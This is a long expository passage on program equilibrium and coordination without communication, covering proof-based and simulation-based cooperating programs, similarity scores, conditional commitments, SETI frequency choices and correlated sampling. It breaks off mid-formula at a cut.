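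Their proof relies on a symmetry between the two actions. The proof system is PA with a name for each action and an axiom that one name stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the names throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length, and swapping them throughout DupocBot's code gives CupodBot.

Swapping the names "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the match between DupocBot and CupodBot reverses both programs' actions, but the match is still between the same two programs, with their roles exchanged. DupocBot must therefore do the opposite of what CupodBot does. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

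When CupodBot plays DupocBot, neither finds the proof it searches for, so each falls back on its default. CupodBot cooperates, but no proof of this is short enough for DupocBot to find. CupodBot loses because DupocBot defects and CupodBot finds no proof that it will.

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the code, which is about 159,000 lines long and uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

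Some matches remain undecided. For example, a program might search for a proof that its opponent's text is exactly CupodBot's, defect if it finds one, and otherwise cooperate. This program always cooperates with DupocBot because its search fails, but to verify this, DupocBot would have to prove within *k* characters that a search through all proofs of up to *k* characters fails.

Such a proof doesn't always fit within the limit of *k* characters. For example, a program could search for a proof within that limit that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the search succeeded, the program would cooperate and the proven statement would be false. So the search fails and the program defects, which makes the statement true even though it has no proof that short. Whether DupocBot can find the proof it needs depends on an open question about how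 long proofs of limited consistency have to be. For large *k*, either both programs cooperate or DupocBot defects against a partner that cooperates with it.

### Three or more players

Running the other programs becomes harder when there are more of them. Suppose each of three ε-grounded programs runs both of the others whenever it doesn't cooperate immediately. Each run then starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average, which is more than one if ε is below 1/2. Cooper and colleagues show that the simulations may then never end. If *h* is the probability that a run finishes, then

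*h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*²,

because a run finishes if it cooperates immediately or if both of the runs it starts finish. The relevant solution is *h* = ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, the programs finish only one time in nine.

Sometimes each program only needs to run one other program, chosen at random. Suppose each of three players either gives 1 to everyone, including themselves, or keeps 2. If each program cooperates immediately with probability ε and otherwise copies a randomly chosen opponent, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3. This works because defecting hurts both of the other players, so nobody needs to know who defected first.

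This approach fails when a punishment has to target the right player. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 can punish player 2 or player 3 only by taking 3 points from one and giving them to the other. If player 1 runs player 3's program and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 3 defected first or was punishing player 2, and so doesn't know which of them to punish.

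One solution is to give every program the same sequence of random numbers. Each program finds the first number below ε, and its position determines the number of levels of simulation. When a program runs the others, it passes on the sequence with some numbers removed from the start, so they act as if they were at an earlier level. The simulations then always end. The number of runs can still grow exponentially, but most are duplicates, so a program can save time by storing the results.

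Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for programs with this shared randomness. The programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minmax payoff, including payoffs that require the players to randomise together. Without shared randomness, no simulation-based programs can sustain all the outcomes that text matching can. In their counterexample, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If only one defects, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9.

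To deter the first pirate from defecting, the other two must both hire lawyers at the same time. Without shared random numbers, each program sets its simulation depth separately, so one may detect a defection that the other misses. If only one hires a lawyer, the defector keeps the 14. Cooper and colleagues prove that no choice of depths solves this for all three pirates.

The problem disappears in games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to every player's payoff, whatever the others do. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is such a game, since each player either gives 3 or takes 1. In such games, simulation-based programs can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than their minmax payoff, even if each program uses its own random numbers.

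### Seeing only how alike the programs are

Programs may not need to read each other's code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each program receives only a number measuring how different the two programs are. That number might come from a mediator, or from the parties' knowledge that they built their programs from the same code.

In the simplest example, each player chooses a threshold, and their program cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than the threshold. That number is the difference between the two thresholds plus random noise, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 and is independent for each program. If both players choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate. Suppose player 1 lowers theirs to 1 − *x*, where *x* is at most 1/2. Player 1 now defects with probability 2*x*, but the difference between the thresholds also makes player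 2 defect with probability *x*. With the payoffs used here, player 1 expects

3(1 − *x*) + 2*x* = 3 − *x*,

so the change doesn't pay.

Near misses reduce the players' payoffs much less than with the copy-checker. If player 1 chooses 1 and player 2 chooses 0.9, player 1 cooperates with probability 0.9 and player 2 with probability 0.8. Their expected payoffs are 2.5 and 2.9, while two copy-checkers that differed by a single space would get 1 each. The players must still choose among several equilibria. Any shared threshold above 0 and up to 1 is an equilibrium, and so is any pair of thresholds at or below 0, which leads both players to defect. A threshold of 1 is the obvious choice because it is best for both.

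Which outcomes can be equilibria depends on how the difference between programs is measured. Any outcome that gives each player at least their minmax payoff, even a very unequal one, is an equilibrium under some measure. More natural measures allow fewer outcomes. Suppose the game is symmetric and each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff. Suppose also that the measure treats the players alike, never rates a program as closer to another program than to its own copy, and gives little information once two programs are very different. Then the players get equal payoffs in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both of them.

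The paper also tests whether neural networks can learn to cooperate in this way. The networks played a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. When the networks took turns adapting to each other, all 26 runs ended at or near mutual defection. In another 28 runs, each network first trained separately to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. The pair reached a partly cooperative equilibrium in 26 of these, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. Both networks in a pair went through the same kind of training, so they shared a method even though they hadn't trained together.

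A similarity score is less useful if it doesn't depend on the programs that the players submit. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine language models how similar they were to the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, but GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. A model that defects in this setup doesn't lower its similarity score, so cooperating makes sense only if the model treats its own choice as evidence about the other player's. With these payoffs, it would need to think that if it switched to defection, the other player would too with probability at least 1/3. Some models also responded to scores that were random noise, so anyone who could invent a score could exploit them.

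### What the parties still have to share

Proof-based programs don't have to use the same axioms. Suppose A and B search for proofs in two different systems that both include PA. A proof in PA that both programs cooperate would count as a proof in either system, so both searches would succeed. PA can prove this too, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. But each program needs a precise description of the other's programming language to state what it is trying to prove. A program that simulates its opponent needs a working interpreter for that language.

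Both sides also need enough computing power. A DupocBot whose limit is too low defects against a partner that would have cooperated. Two ε-grounded programs with ε = 0.1 need more than 50 nested runs about 0.5% of the time, so a strict time limit would occasionally stop them before they reached an answer.

The parties must also agree on what counts as cooperation. Suppose a program cooperates 95% of the time. DupocBot can't prove that the program will cooperate, so it always defects, and the program's author gets 0.05 on average. Against the same program, the ε-grounded program with ε = 0.1 cooperates 95.5% of the time, and the author gets about 2.9. Oesterheld tells Filan that it isn't clear how severely a program should respond to a small deviation like this, and that researchers still have no formal definition of the robustness they want. In a game with several good outcomes, two proof-based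 programs that look for different outcomes can both fail to find a proof, even though each would have accepted a deal.

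## Combining commitments and conditions

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, someone writing a copy-checker has little to decide besides the wording. In a larger game, someone writing a cross-referring contract, which identifies its counterpart by its exact text, must also choose a target outcome and a punishment for each player who might deviate. If two players have ten actions each, there are 10 × 10 = 100 possible targets, and each player has ten actions with which to punish the other. That makes 100 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 specifications, each of which a player could word in many ways.

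More players make this much worse. If *n* players have *m* actions each, there are *m*ⁿ targets, and the others can punish each of the *n* possible deviators in *m*ⁿ⁻¹ ways, so the total number of specifications is *m* to the power *n*². Three players with ten actions each have a billion specifications to choose from, and four have 10¹⁶.

Players can ignore specifications that aren't equilibria, but how much this helps depends on the game. The Prisoner's Dilemma has 16 specifications, of which only two are equilibria. In both, players punish deviation by defecting, but only the one that targets mutual cooperation gives each player 3. In a game with ten actions where both players get 1 if they choose the same action and nothing otherwise, any of the ten matching outcomes can be the target, and any punishment works because a deviator can never get more than 1. So 1,000 of the 10,000 specifications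 are equilibria, and they all give each player 1.

### The same goal with different punishments

Two parties can want the same outcome and still fail to match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, each player either gives the other 3 or takes 1. In a version with a third action, a player can instead fine the other 2 and earn nothing. Both parties want mutual giving, but party 1 writes a contract that punishes deviators by taking, and party 2 writes one that punishes them with a fine. Because the contracts differ, each treats the other as a deviation. Party 1 takes and party 2 fines, so party 1 gets 1 − 2 = −1 and party 2 gets 0, instead of the 3 each would get from mutual giving.

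Either punishment would have deterred deviation, since a deviator gets at most 1 against a player who takes and at most −1 against a player who fines, both less than 3. The parties failed to match because of a clause that neither would have used if they had matched. The harsher punishment also makes a failure to match worse. If their commitments differ in some other detail, the parties get −2 each when both chose fines and 1 each when both chose taking. A party that is unsure of matching therefore has a reason to choose the mildest punishment that still deters, which gives both parties some basis for choosing the same one.

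The problem doesn't arise for Celik and Peters, whose contracts contain no punishments. Without punishments, an author has 100 specifications to choose from instead of 10,000.

### Conditions on conditions

Conditions add possibilities even faster than punishments do. Suppose a commitment cooperates or defects depending on three yes-or-no facts about the other commitment, such as whether it has the same target, whether it has the same punishment and whether it finishes within a time limit. The answers can combine in eight ways, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. With five facts there are more than 4 billion. Two parties may check the same three facts and still use different rules, if one requires all three and the other requires only any two.

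A player can also make its action depend on the other player's. Such a rule must give a response to every action the other player might take. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) gives a formula for the number of these rules. When each player has ten actions, the formula gives each of them 10¹⁰, or ten billion, rules to choose from. With two actions each, there are four: always cooperate, always defect, match the other player, or do the opposite.

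One can go further and write rules that respond to the other player's rule. Kalai and colleagues describe a hierarchy of this kind that Nigel Howard (not the Howard of the copy-checker) built in 1971. At each level, a player specifies a response to every rule on the level below. The number of rules is therefore the number of actions raised to the power of the previous level's count:

| Level | What the rule responds to | Two actions each | Ten actions each |
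|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | The other's action | 4 | 10¹⁰ |
| 2 | The other's level-1 rule | 16 | 1 followed by ten billion zeros |
| 3 | The other's level-2 rule | 65,536 | 10 to the power of the number above |

The hierarchy determines the outcome when one party writes a level-2 rule and the other writes a level-1 rule. But a level-2 rule doesn't specify a response to another level-2 rule, so two parties writing separately would have to know which of them should write a rule one level higher. Kalai and colleagues note that the model found few applications, perhaps because of its complexity.

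### Commitments with no consistent outcome, or several

The difficulty starts at level 1, when both players write rules about each other's actions. Let *s*₁ be player 1's rule and *s*₂ player 2's. A pair of actions (*a*₁, *a*₂) satisfies both rules if

*a*₁ = *s*₁(*a*₂) and *a*₂ = *s*₂(*a*₁).

Such a pair is a fixed point, meaning that applying the two rules to it gives the same pair back.

The two shops that each promise to undercut the other by $50 have no fixed point, because together their promises would make each price $100 lower than itself. If the shops adjusted their prices in turn, they would never stop, as Kalai, Kalai and colleagues point out in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007), an earlier version of the same work. If each shop adds "but never below zero" to its promise, there is exactly one fixed point, where both prices are zero.

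In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the four rules make 16 pairs. Twelve of these have exactly one fixed point, because at least one player ignores what the other does. There are two fixed points when both players match, and also when both do the opposite. The remaining two pairs, in which one player matches and the other does the opposite, have none.

Problems become more common as the number of actions grows. If two players, each with ten actions, chose their rules at random, they would have no fixed point about 33% of the time, exactly one 41% of the time and several 26% of the time. People don't write rules at random, but their rules aren't guaranteed to produce a single consistent outcome unless something else in the game ensures it.

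### A fixed space of commitments

Kalai and colleagues fix in advance which commitments the players may choose and what outcome each pair of commitments produces. For the shops, an advertisement could contain a posted price and a rule that responds to the other shop's *posted* price, rather than to the price it ends up charging. If both post $500 and promise to undercut the other's posted price by $50, both sell at $450. The newspaper has to require this format, and both shops have to know it.

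Their folk theorem uses a more general format. It covers games such as this one, in which two players each fight or relinquish:

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Player 1 relinquishes | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The players would like to toss a coin to decide who relinquishes, which would give them 5 each on average. If they randomise separately, the best they can both get is 3⅛, by each fighting with probability 5/8.

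In Kalai and colleagues' format, each player submits a lottery over the four outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the lotteries match, the fractional part of the two numbers' sum determines the outcome. Suppose both lotteries give player 1 the win for results up to 0.5 and player 2 the win above that. If the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3, the result is 0.3 and player 1 wins. Neither player can rig the draw if the other picks a number uniformly at random, because the result is then uniformly random too. If the lotteries differ, both players use their fallbacks. With fighting as the fallback, a player who submits a different lottery gets at most 2.

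Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any finite two-player game, a single space of this kind is enough for a full folk theorem. Players can also play the original game without committing.

Under this format, the commitments of the two parties who chose different punishments would have matched, because it compares only the lotteries. One party's fallback could be to take and the other's to fine. But the parties must list the outcomes in the same order, and the proof requires an ordering that all players know in advance. A player who lists the outcomes from left to right and top to bottom writes the coin toss as (0, ½, ½, 0). A player who puts mutual relinquishing second writes it as (0, 0, ½, ½). The entries differ, so both players fight and get 2.

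Lotteries also greatly enlarge the set of targets. Even if every probability must be a whole tenth, there are 286 lotteries over four outcomes and about 43 trillion over the hundred outcomes of a game in which two players have ten actions each. Kalai and colleagues compare the players' problem to that of a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They find it "hard to imagine" that the two would do so without communication.

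A small space of commitments can do much better, and can even replace communication. In another of their examples, treasure is buried in one of three places, each equally likely. Player 1 lives at the first place and player 2 at the second. Each knows only whether the treasure is at their own home, and digging it up takes both of them. If they can only choose where to go, they succeed at most two-thirds of the time. Suppose instead that each can choose between two commitments, called stubborn and flexible. A stubborn player stays at home. A flexible player goes to the other player's home if the other is stubborn, and to the third place if the other is also flexible. If each player chooses the stubborn commitment exactly when the treasure is at their own home, they always meet at the right place. This plan is easy to find because each player has only two commitments, and the names suggest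 how to use them.

### Rules that select an outcome

Players could instead keep writing rules about each other's actions and let a further rule decide what happens when there are no fixed points or several. Bastianello and Ismail count two rules as an agreement if one fixed point is at least as good for every player as any other. If there is no such fixed point, both players get nothing. In a variant, they get the average payoff over the fixed points, or, if there are none, over all outcomes that satisfy at least one player's rule. The Prisoner's Dilemma then gives these payoffs:

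| Rules | Fixed points | Nothing without agreement | Averages without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | Both cooperate; both defect | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Both do the opposite | One cooperates and the other defects, either way round | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| One matches and the other does the opposite | None | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Under this rule, two players who each promise to match the other end up cooperating, although their promises alone don't require it. Someone has to know both players' payoffs to apply the rule, and someone has to enforce the outcome. The rule also doesn't help when the players rank the fixed points differently. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players who promise to match each other have one fixed point with payoffs of 2 and 1 and another with payoffs of 1 and 2, so they count as disagreeing.

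The mechanism in *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (Heitzig, 2025) instead chooses the largest contributions at which nobody exceeds what their own rule allows. Each player's rule sets how much they will contribute to something that benefits everyone, such as cutting emissions, given what the others contribute. A rule may never reduce a player's contribution when others contribute more, which excludes the player who does the opposite of what others do. With ten possible levels each, this restriction cuts the number of rules per player from ten billion to 92,378.

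The numbers in the rules don't have to match. Suppose one country offers to cut emissions by 10 units if the other cuts at least 6, and the other offers to cut 8 if the first cuts at least 9. The mechanism selects cuts of 10 and 8, because each exceeds what the other country asked for. A contract that required an exact counterpart would fail here. Heitzig's example is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which US states commit to an electoral reform on condition that enough other states do the same.

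Players still have to agree on what counts as contributing more, and their commitments can still fail to match. If the second country had asked for a cut of 11, neither would have cut more than it would have anyway. Heitzig proves that any outcome at least as good for every player as having no commitments can be an equilibrium, even if it is inefficient. Efficiency is guaranteed only if an equilibrium must also withstand groups of players changing their rules together.

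### Reconciling several offers

A party that asks for a lot may lose a modest deal that both sides would have accepted. *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026) therefore lets each player make two offers of the form "I will contribute this much if the others contribute at least that much in total". The mechanism looks for a combination of contributions that fits at least one of each player's offers. If several fit, it picks one at random, and if none does, everyone takes a default action.

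Suppose country A offers 4 units in return for 3, or 8 in return for 8, while country B offers 3 in return for 4, or 7 in return for 8. The larger offers don't match, because A wants 8 and B offers only 7, but the smaller ones do, so A contributes 4 and B contributes 3. If each country had made only its larger offer, both would have fallen back on the default. If A had asked for 7 instead of 8, both pairs of offers would have matched, and the mechanism would have chosen one at random.

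Oechssler intends the mechanism for repeated use. After each round, it replaces everyone's offers with ones that describe the chosen outcome, and that outcome becomes the starting point for the next round. Under Oechssler's assumptions about how players revise their offers, they eventually reach an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. This result doesn't help parties who make their offers only once. For them, everyone taking the default action is still one of many equilibria.

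Some evidence suggests that people can use such mechanisms. Oechssler cites experiments in which a related version worked for groups of up to 15 people. A fundraiser for Ukraine raised more than €60,000 with promises of the form "I will give *X* euros if at least *X* people promise to give at least *X* euros". The organisers had chosen the format, so the donors didn't have to guess it.

### Hydrogen times pi

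In the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), there is no organiser to choose a format, so a sender and a receiver who have never been in contact must each pick a radio frequency. According to Wright (2020), in *Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI*, Schelling himself cited the proposal to listen at 1,420 MHz, where hydrogen atoms naturally emit radio waves, as an example of a focal point. But a sender might multiply this frequency by a mathematical constant to avoid confusion with natural hydrogen emissions.

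Blair, Norris and colleagues (1991), in *A Test for the Interstellar Contact Channel Hypothesis in SETI*, chose π and searched 100 targets, nearly all of them nearby stars, at 4.462 GHz. They considered π the natural choice but admitted that one could argue for *e* or the golden mean. Other researchers have combined similar ingredients in other ways:

| Recipe | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Hydrogen line | 1.420 GHz |
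| Hydrogen line × π | 4.462 GHz |
| Hydrogen line ÷ π | 0.452 GHz |
| Hydrogen line × 2π | 8.925 GHz |
| Hydroxyl line × *e* | 4.532 GHz |
| Sum of the hydroxyl and hydrogen lines × *e* | 8.393 GHz |
| Time for light to circle a hydrogen atom, combined with a constant of electromagnetism | 2.557 GHz |

Even people who both choose hydrogen and π can end up at different frequencies. *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* recommends dividing hydrogen's wavelength by π, which is the same as multiplying its frequency by π. *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (2017), which describes a pretend alien message, multiplies the wavelength by π instead. The two frequencies differ by a factor of π², or almost ten.

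By 1993, two of the Australian researchers had listed 55 such frequencies. In 1995, Zadnik, Winterflood and colleagues searched five of them and found nothing (*Interstellar Communication Channel Search of 49 Target Stars Closer than 11.5 pc*). *Alternative Standard Frequencies for Interstellar Communication* (2017) proposed 2.557 GHz.

A sender also has to decide whose motion to correct for, because motion shifts the signal's frequency. Earth's motion around the Sun can shift a 4.462 GHz signal by about 450 kHz, but Blair and colleagues searched bands at most 50 kHz wide. They couldn't tell which correction was right, so they tried three and hoped to add a fourth. Two spectral lines, four constants (π, 2π, *e* and the golden mean), a choice between multiplying and dividing, and four corrections already give 2 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 64 channels.

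Wright tries to avoid relying on the properties of any particular atom by starting from the Planck energy, which is built from fundamental physical constants, and multiplying it repeatedly by the fine-structure constant, about 1/137. This gives a series of frequencies, including 26.158 GHz and 190.89 MHz. But Wright lists many choices that another civilisation might make differently, such as whether to include a factor of 2π in Planck's constant or to use the charge of the electron or a third of it. Wright sees no strong argument that these frequencies are better than earlier proposals.

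Blair was somewhat encouraged that several people had independently thought of similar frequencies. But they had all learned the same physics in the same notation, so their agreement is weak evidence of what an alien would choose.

Better equipment has made the choice of frequency less important. Some receivers now search billions of frequencies at once, though Wright notes that they can detect weaker signals if they concentrate on a short list. A sender can also broadcast on several frequencies, and only one has to match the receiver's. A party to a conditional commitment can't widen its search as safely, because a commitment that accepts more texts may accept one that defects, while a receiver that listens to more channels just gets more false alarms.

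Place and time still require a guess, since a telescope can't watch the whole sky all the time. *A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point* (Gerrard and Sheikh, 2026) searches directly away from the Sun. Astronomers on a planet in that direction would see Earth pass in front of the Sun at that time of year, and might choose that moment to send a signal. The survey scans everything from 2,356 to 3,700 MHz, so it doesn't have to guess a frequency within that range. It had completed about 12% of its 87,660 pointings by September 2026. The astronomers plan to look again at ten positions where they found signals of interest. The survey assumes that the senders also look for planets by watching them cross their stars, and that they time their signals to arrive when Earth is halfway across.

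## How the chance of agreement falls as the options multiply

If a sender and a receiver each picked one of the 64 radio channels at random, they would match one time in 64. With *n* options, the chance is 1/*n*. No method does better if the players have no shared labels, because player 2 is equally likely to land on any of the *n* options whatever player 1 picks. Two copy-checkers whose authors chose at random among *n* wordings would average a payoff of 1 + 2/*n* each, which is 2 with two wordings and 1.002 with a thousand.

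Real wordings are easier to match than this, because anyone who knows the language can tell two texts apart and look for one that stands out. But players who notice different features can do worse than 1/*n*, and may even fail to match every time. Players who share a suitable way of choosing can do far better than 1/*n*, and in some cases the number of options doesn't affect their chance of agreeing.

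### Learning from a failed attempt

Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied players who face the same coordination game repeatedly and see each other's choices. The players start without common labels, so they have to treat indistinguishable options alike and follow the same strategy, as Goyal and Janssen (1996) explain in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* The first round then creates labels. If the players' first choices don't match, one option becomes "the one I chose", another becomes "the one you chose", and the rest are options nobody has chosen.

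With three options, these labels guarantee a match by the second round, because a miss leaves only one option that nobody has chosen. The players need 1⅔ rounds on average. Two options are harder than three, because a miss leaves no unchosen option. Each player can only stay or switch, and they miss again if both do the same, so they decide by tossing coins and need two rounds on average. In some of Haller and Crawford's examples, players sometimes start with an action that is worse for them whatever the other does, hoping to create a useful precedent.

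Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021), in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, found the best method for every number of options, for two players who need to match only once. Their "wait-or-move" method starts with a random choice. After a miss, each player tosses a coin to decide between their own first choice and their partner's. They match when exactly one of them moves, which happens half the time, so they need two more rounds on average. With *m* options, the average is

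1 + 2(1 − 1/*m*) = 3 − 2/*m*.

In the other method, "loop avoidance", both players choose among the options nobody has tried, as long as the number of options is odd. Each miss uses up two options, so eventually only one is left.

| Options | Fewest rounds on average | Best method for the average | Rounds needed to guarantee a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Wait-or-move | No guarantee possible |
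| 3 | 1⅔ | Loop avoidance | 2 |
| 4 | 2½ | Many are equally good | No guarantee possible |
| 5 | 2⅓ | Loop avoidance | 3 |
| 6 | 2⅔ | Wait-or-move | No guarantee possible |
| 7 | 2 5/7 | Wait-or-move | 4 |
| 100 | 2.98 | Wait-or-move | No guarantee possible |
| 101 | 2.98 | Wait-or-move | 51 |

The average never reaches three rounds, however many options there are. Kuusisto and Rönnholm also prove that, except when there are three options, matching games are the hardest two-player games of their size in which each combination of choices either wins or loses. They warn that two computers using the same pseudorandom number generator might switch in exactly the same rounds and never meet.

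The players can do this well only because they see where their partner went. *Faster Symmetric Rendezvous on Four or More Locations* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2026) studies two people who search *n* places for each other and learn only that they haven't met yet. If they could agree on roles, one would wait while the other searched, and they would meet after (*n* − 1)/2 steps on average. If both have to follow the same strategy, the best known one takes about 0.829*n* steps when *n* is large, and no strategy can take fewer than about 0.639*n*. With 100 places, the best known strategy takes about 83 steps, compared with fewer than three rounds for players who see each other's choices.

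Parties who write their commitments once get only the first round, so without labels their chance of agreement stays at 1/*n*. Later rounds would matter to parties who could read a failed commitment and submit a new one, as the language models did in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's ten-round games. Two copy-checking authors could then each toss a coin to decide whether to keep their own text or adopt the other's.

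### Choosing among equally good methods

Players who both use a good method can still miss if they use different ones. Kuusisto and Rönnholm call this a "meta-coordination problem". They argue that it disappears when only one method is best, as is the case for the average number of rounds with any number of options except four. But the players must also have the same goal. With seven options, a player who wants the lowest average uses wait-or-move, while one who wants a guarantee uses loop avoidance. If they miss in the first round, they are certain to miss in the second, because the wait-or-move player chooses between the two options already tried and the loop-avoidance player chooses among the other five.

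Players who have to keep matching face another problem after their first match. Haller and Crawford say that the players can repeat the successful choices or alternate between them and the other matching pair. Goyal and Janssen object that this leaves two equally good rules and no way to choose between them. Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, considers two options and two rounds, with a payoff of 1 per match. If both players use the same rule, they match with probability 1/2 in the first round and 3/4 in the second, so they expect 1.25 in total. (Bhaskar's payoff table has 1.5, which doesn't fit these probabilities.) If one repeats and the other alternates, they expect 0.75. Players who choose their rule at random therefore expect 1, the same as if they ignored the first round.

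A small conflict of interest can help players choose between repeating a match and swapping roles after it. Suppose that each match gives one player 2 and the other 1, depending on who gives way. If the players will repeat a match, each has a lot to gain from getting their favourite in the first round, so each insists on it with probability 5/7 and they match only 41% of the time. If they will swap after a match, each gets 3 over the two rounds either way, so they have no reason to insist and match half the time. Bhaskar concludes that the swapping rule is better for both, which gives them a reason to expect it from each other.

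Even the rule "do the same again" works only if the players describe the options in the same way. Goyal and Janssen adapt an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which one player calls the options "top" and "bottom", and the other uses words that swap their meanings at a certain date. After that date, each player sticks to what they regard as the same option, but their choices no longer match, and each accuses the other of having changed. Goyal and Janssen conclude that some conventions have to exist before people can learn others.

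People may not find the best method even when there is only one. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* reports that people learned in the optimal way when the task was simple and they had little information, but complexity and irrelevant information hindered them. Even experts don't know the best way for people who can't see each other to meet when there are four or more places to search. From 1990 until recently, the leading candidate was a strategy in which each person repeatedly decides at random whether to stay put or tour all the other places. Cembrano and colleagues improved on it for every number of places from four upwards by linking the starting points of successive tours. With four places, this saves less than a thousandth of a step out of about 2.57. They mention an older suggestion that a survival guide could publish a good strategy for people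 who need to meet somewhere unfamiliar. It would matter more that the guide's readers had read the same page than that the strategy was the best one.

### Taking the first acceptable item on a shared list

Suppose two authors share a list of possible commitments, but each would accept only some of them and doesn't know which ones the other would accept. If the list is in random order, they can each go down it and submit the first item they accept. *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling* (Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues, 2016) traces this method, called MinHash, to work by Andrei Broder in 1997.

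To see how often the authors match, consider the first item on the list that at least one of them accepts. If both accept it, both submit it. If only one does, that author submits it and the other submits something further down. Every item that either author accepts is equally likely to come first, so if A and B are the two sets of acceptable items,

probability of a match = (items in both A and B) / (items in A or B or both).

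Two sets of 100 that share 80 items contain 120 different items between them, so the authors match with probability 80/120 = 2/3 if they use the shared list. If each picked at random from their own set, they would match with probability 80/(100 × 100), or 0.8%. If both sets and their overlap were a thousand times larger, random picking would succeed about once in 125,000 attempts, but the shared list would still give 2/3 because its chance of success depends only on the proportion of overlap.

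A fixed order, such as alphabetical order, works the same way if it is unrelated to what the authors accept. Bavarian and colleagues show that no strategy beats a shared order when each author accepts each item independently with probability *p*. Given any rule for author B, author A does best to rank the items by how likely B is to choose them and take the highest-ranked one that A accepts. B's best reply is then to use the same ranking. With a long list, the chance of a match is *p*/(2 − *p*), which is again 2/3 when *p* is 0.8.

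The list should start with the most widely acceptable items. If each author independently accepts the first item with probability 0.99, they match on it 98% of the time. A focal point plays much the same role as the first item on such a list.

Bavarian's co-author Ronald Rivest found a case in which a shared random order isn't the best method. Each party must choose uniformly from its own set, and the two sets are the same size, share exactly one item, and together cover the whole list. For two sets of ten on a list of 19, the shared order gives a match with probability 1/19, but Rivest's method gives 1/10. Rivest conjectured that no method can improve on the shared order's guarantee when the sets have at least two items in common. Bavarian and colleagues prove parts of this conjecture and leave the general case open.

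The overlap formula applies unchanged to commitments if both authors have the same list, which a Gödel numbering that orders texts by length can provide. Recognising the first acceptable text is harder, because by Rice's theorem no program can check what every text on the list would do. Authors would have to use only texts they can verify, and two authors who verify texts differently would have less overlap.

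### When the parties lean towards different options

Acceptability can also be a matter of degree. Suppose party 1 must choose option X with probability 0.9 and option Y with probability 0.1, while party 2's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. The total variation distance δ between these distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences, here (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. If the parties choose independently, they match with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. Coordinating their choices without changing either party's probabilities could raise this to at most 1 − δ = 0.8, because they can't match on an option more often than the party less likely to choose it does so.

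Correlated sampling gets closer to this limit by giving both parties the same random numbers, while each knows only its own probabilities. It guarantees a match with probability at least

(1 − δ)/(1 + δ),

which is 2/3 when δ = 0.2. The number of options doesn't appear in the formula. Bavarian and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee more than this for every pair of distributions at a given distance.

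Some pairs of distributions can match more often than the guarantee. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) recommends Gumbel sampling, in which every option gets a public random number from a certain bell-like distribution. Each party adds the logarithm of its own probability for that option and picks the option with the highest total. In the example, the choices depend only on the difference between two public numbers. Any difference large enough for party 2 to choose X is also large enough for party 1, so they match 80% of the time, which is the maximum. For two sets of 100 that share 80, where δ is also 0.2, the method is equivalent to using a shared random order, and the parties match 2/3 of the time. The paper proves that Gumbel sampling does at least as well as the older method for every pair of distributions.

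It also applies the method to language models. A common way to speed up a large model is to let a smaller one draft the next few words and have the large one check them. If both use the same random numbers, they often pick the same words without communicating, and the final text doesn't depend on which small model wrote the draft.

The guarantee is only loosely relevant to authors who want to match, because they don't have to follow any probabilities and could both take the first option on a public list. Independent choice, at 66% in the example, is a better model of writing habits. An author's habits make some wordings likelier than others, but people don't consult public random numbers when they choose between single and double quotation marks. Authors who did want to use public random numbers would have to settle on a source and a way to turn the numbers into a choice.

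### Noisy versions of the same cue

Parties' cues often match only roughly. They may have read different editions of the same textbook, or remember the same example slightly differently. Bogdanov and Mossel (2010) study an idealised version of this problem in *On extracting common random bits from correlated sources*. Player 1 receives a string of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Player 2 receives a copy in which each bit has been independently flipped with probability ε. Without communicating, each must produce an answer of *k* bits, and they succeed only if the answers are identical.

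They could simply copy out their first *k* bits, which match with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. Bogdanov and Mossel prove that no method can do better than

2^(−*k*ε/(1 − ε)),

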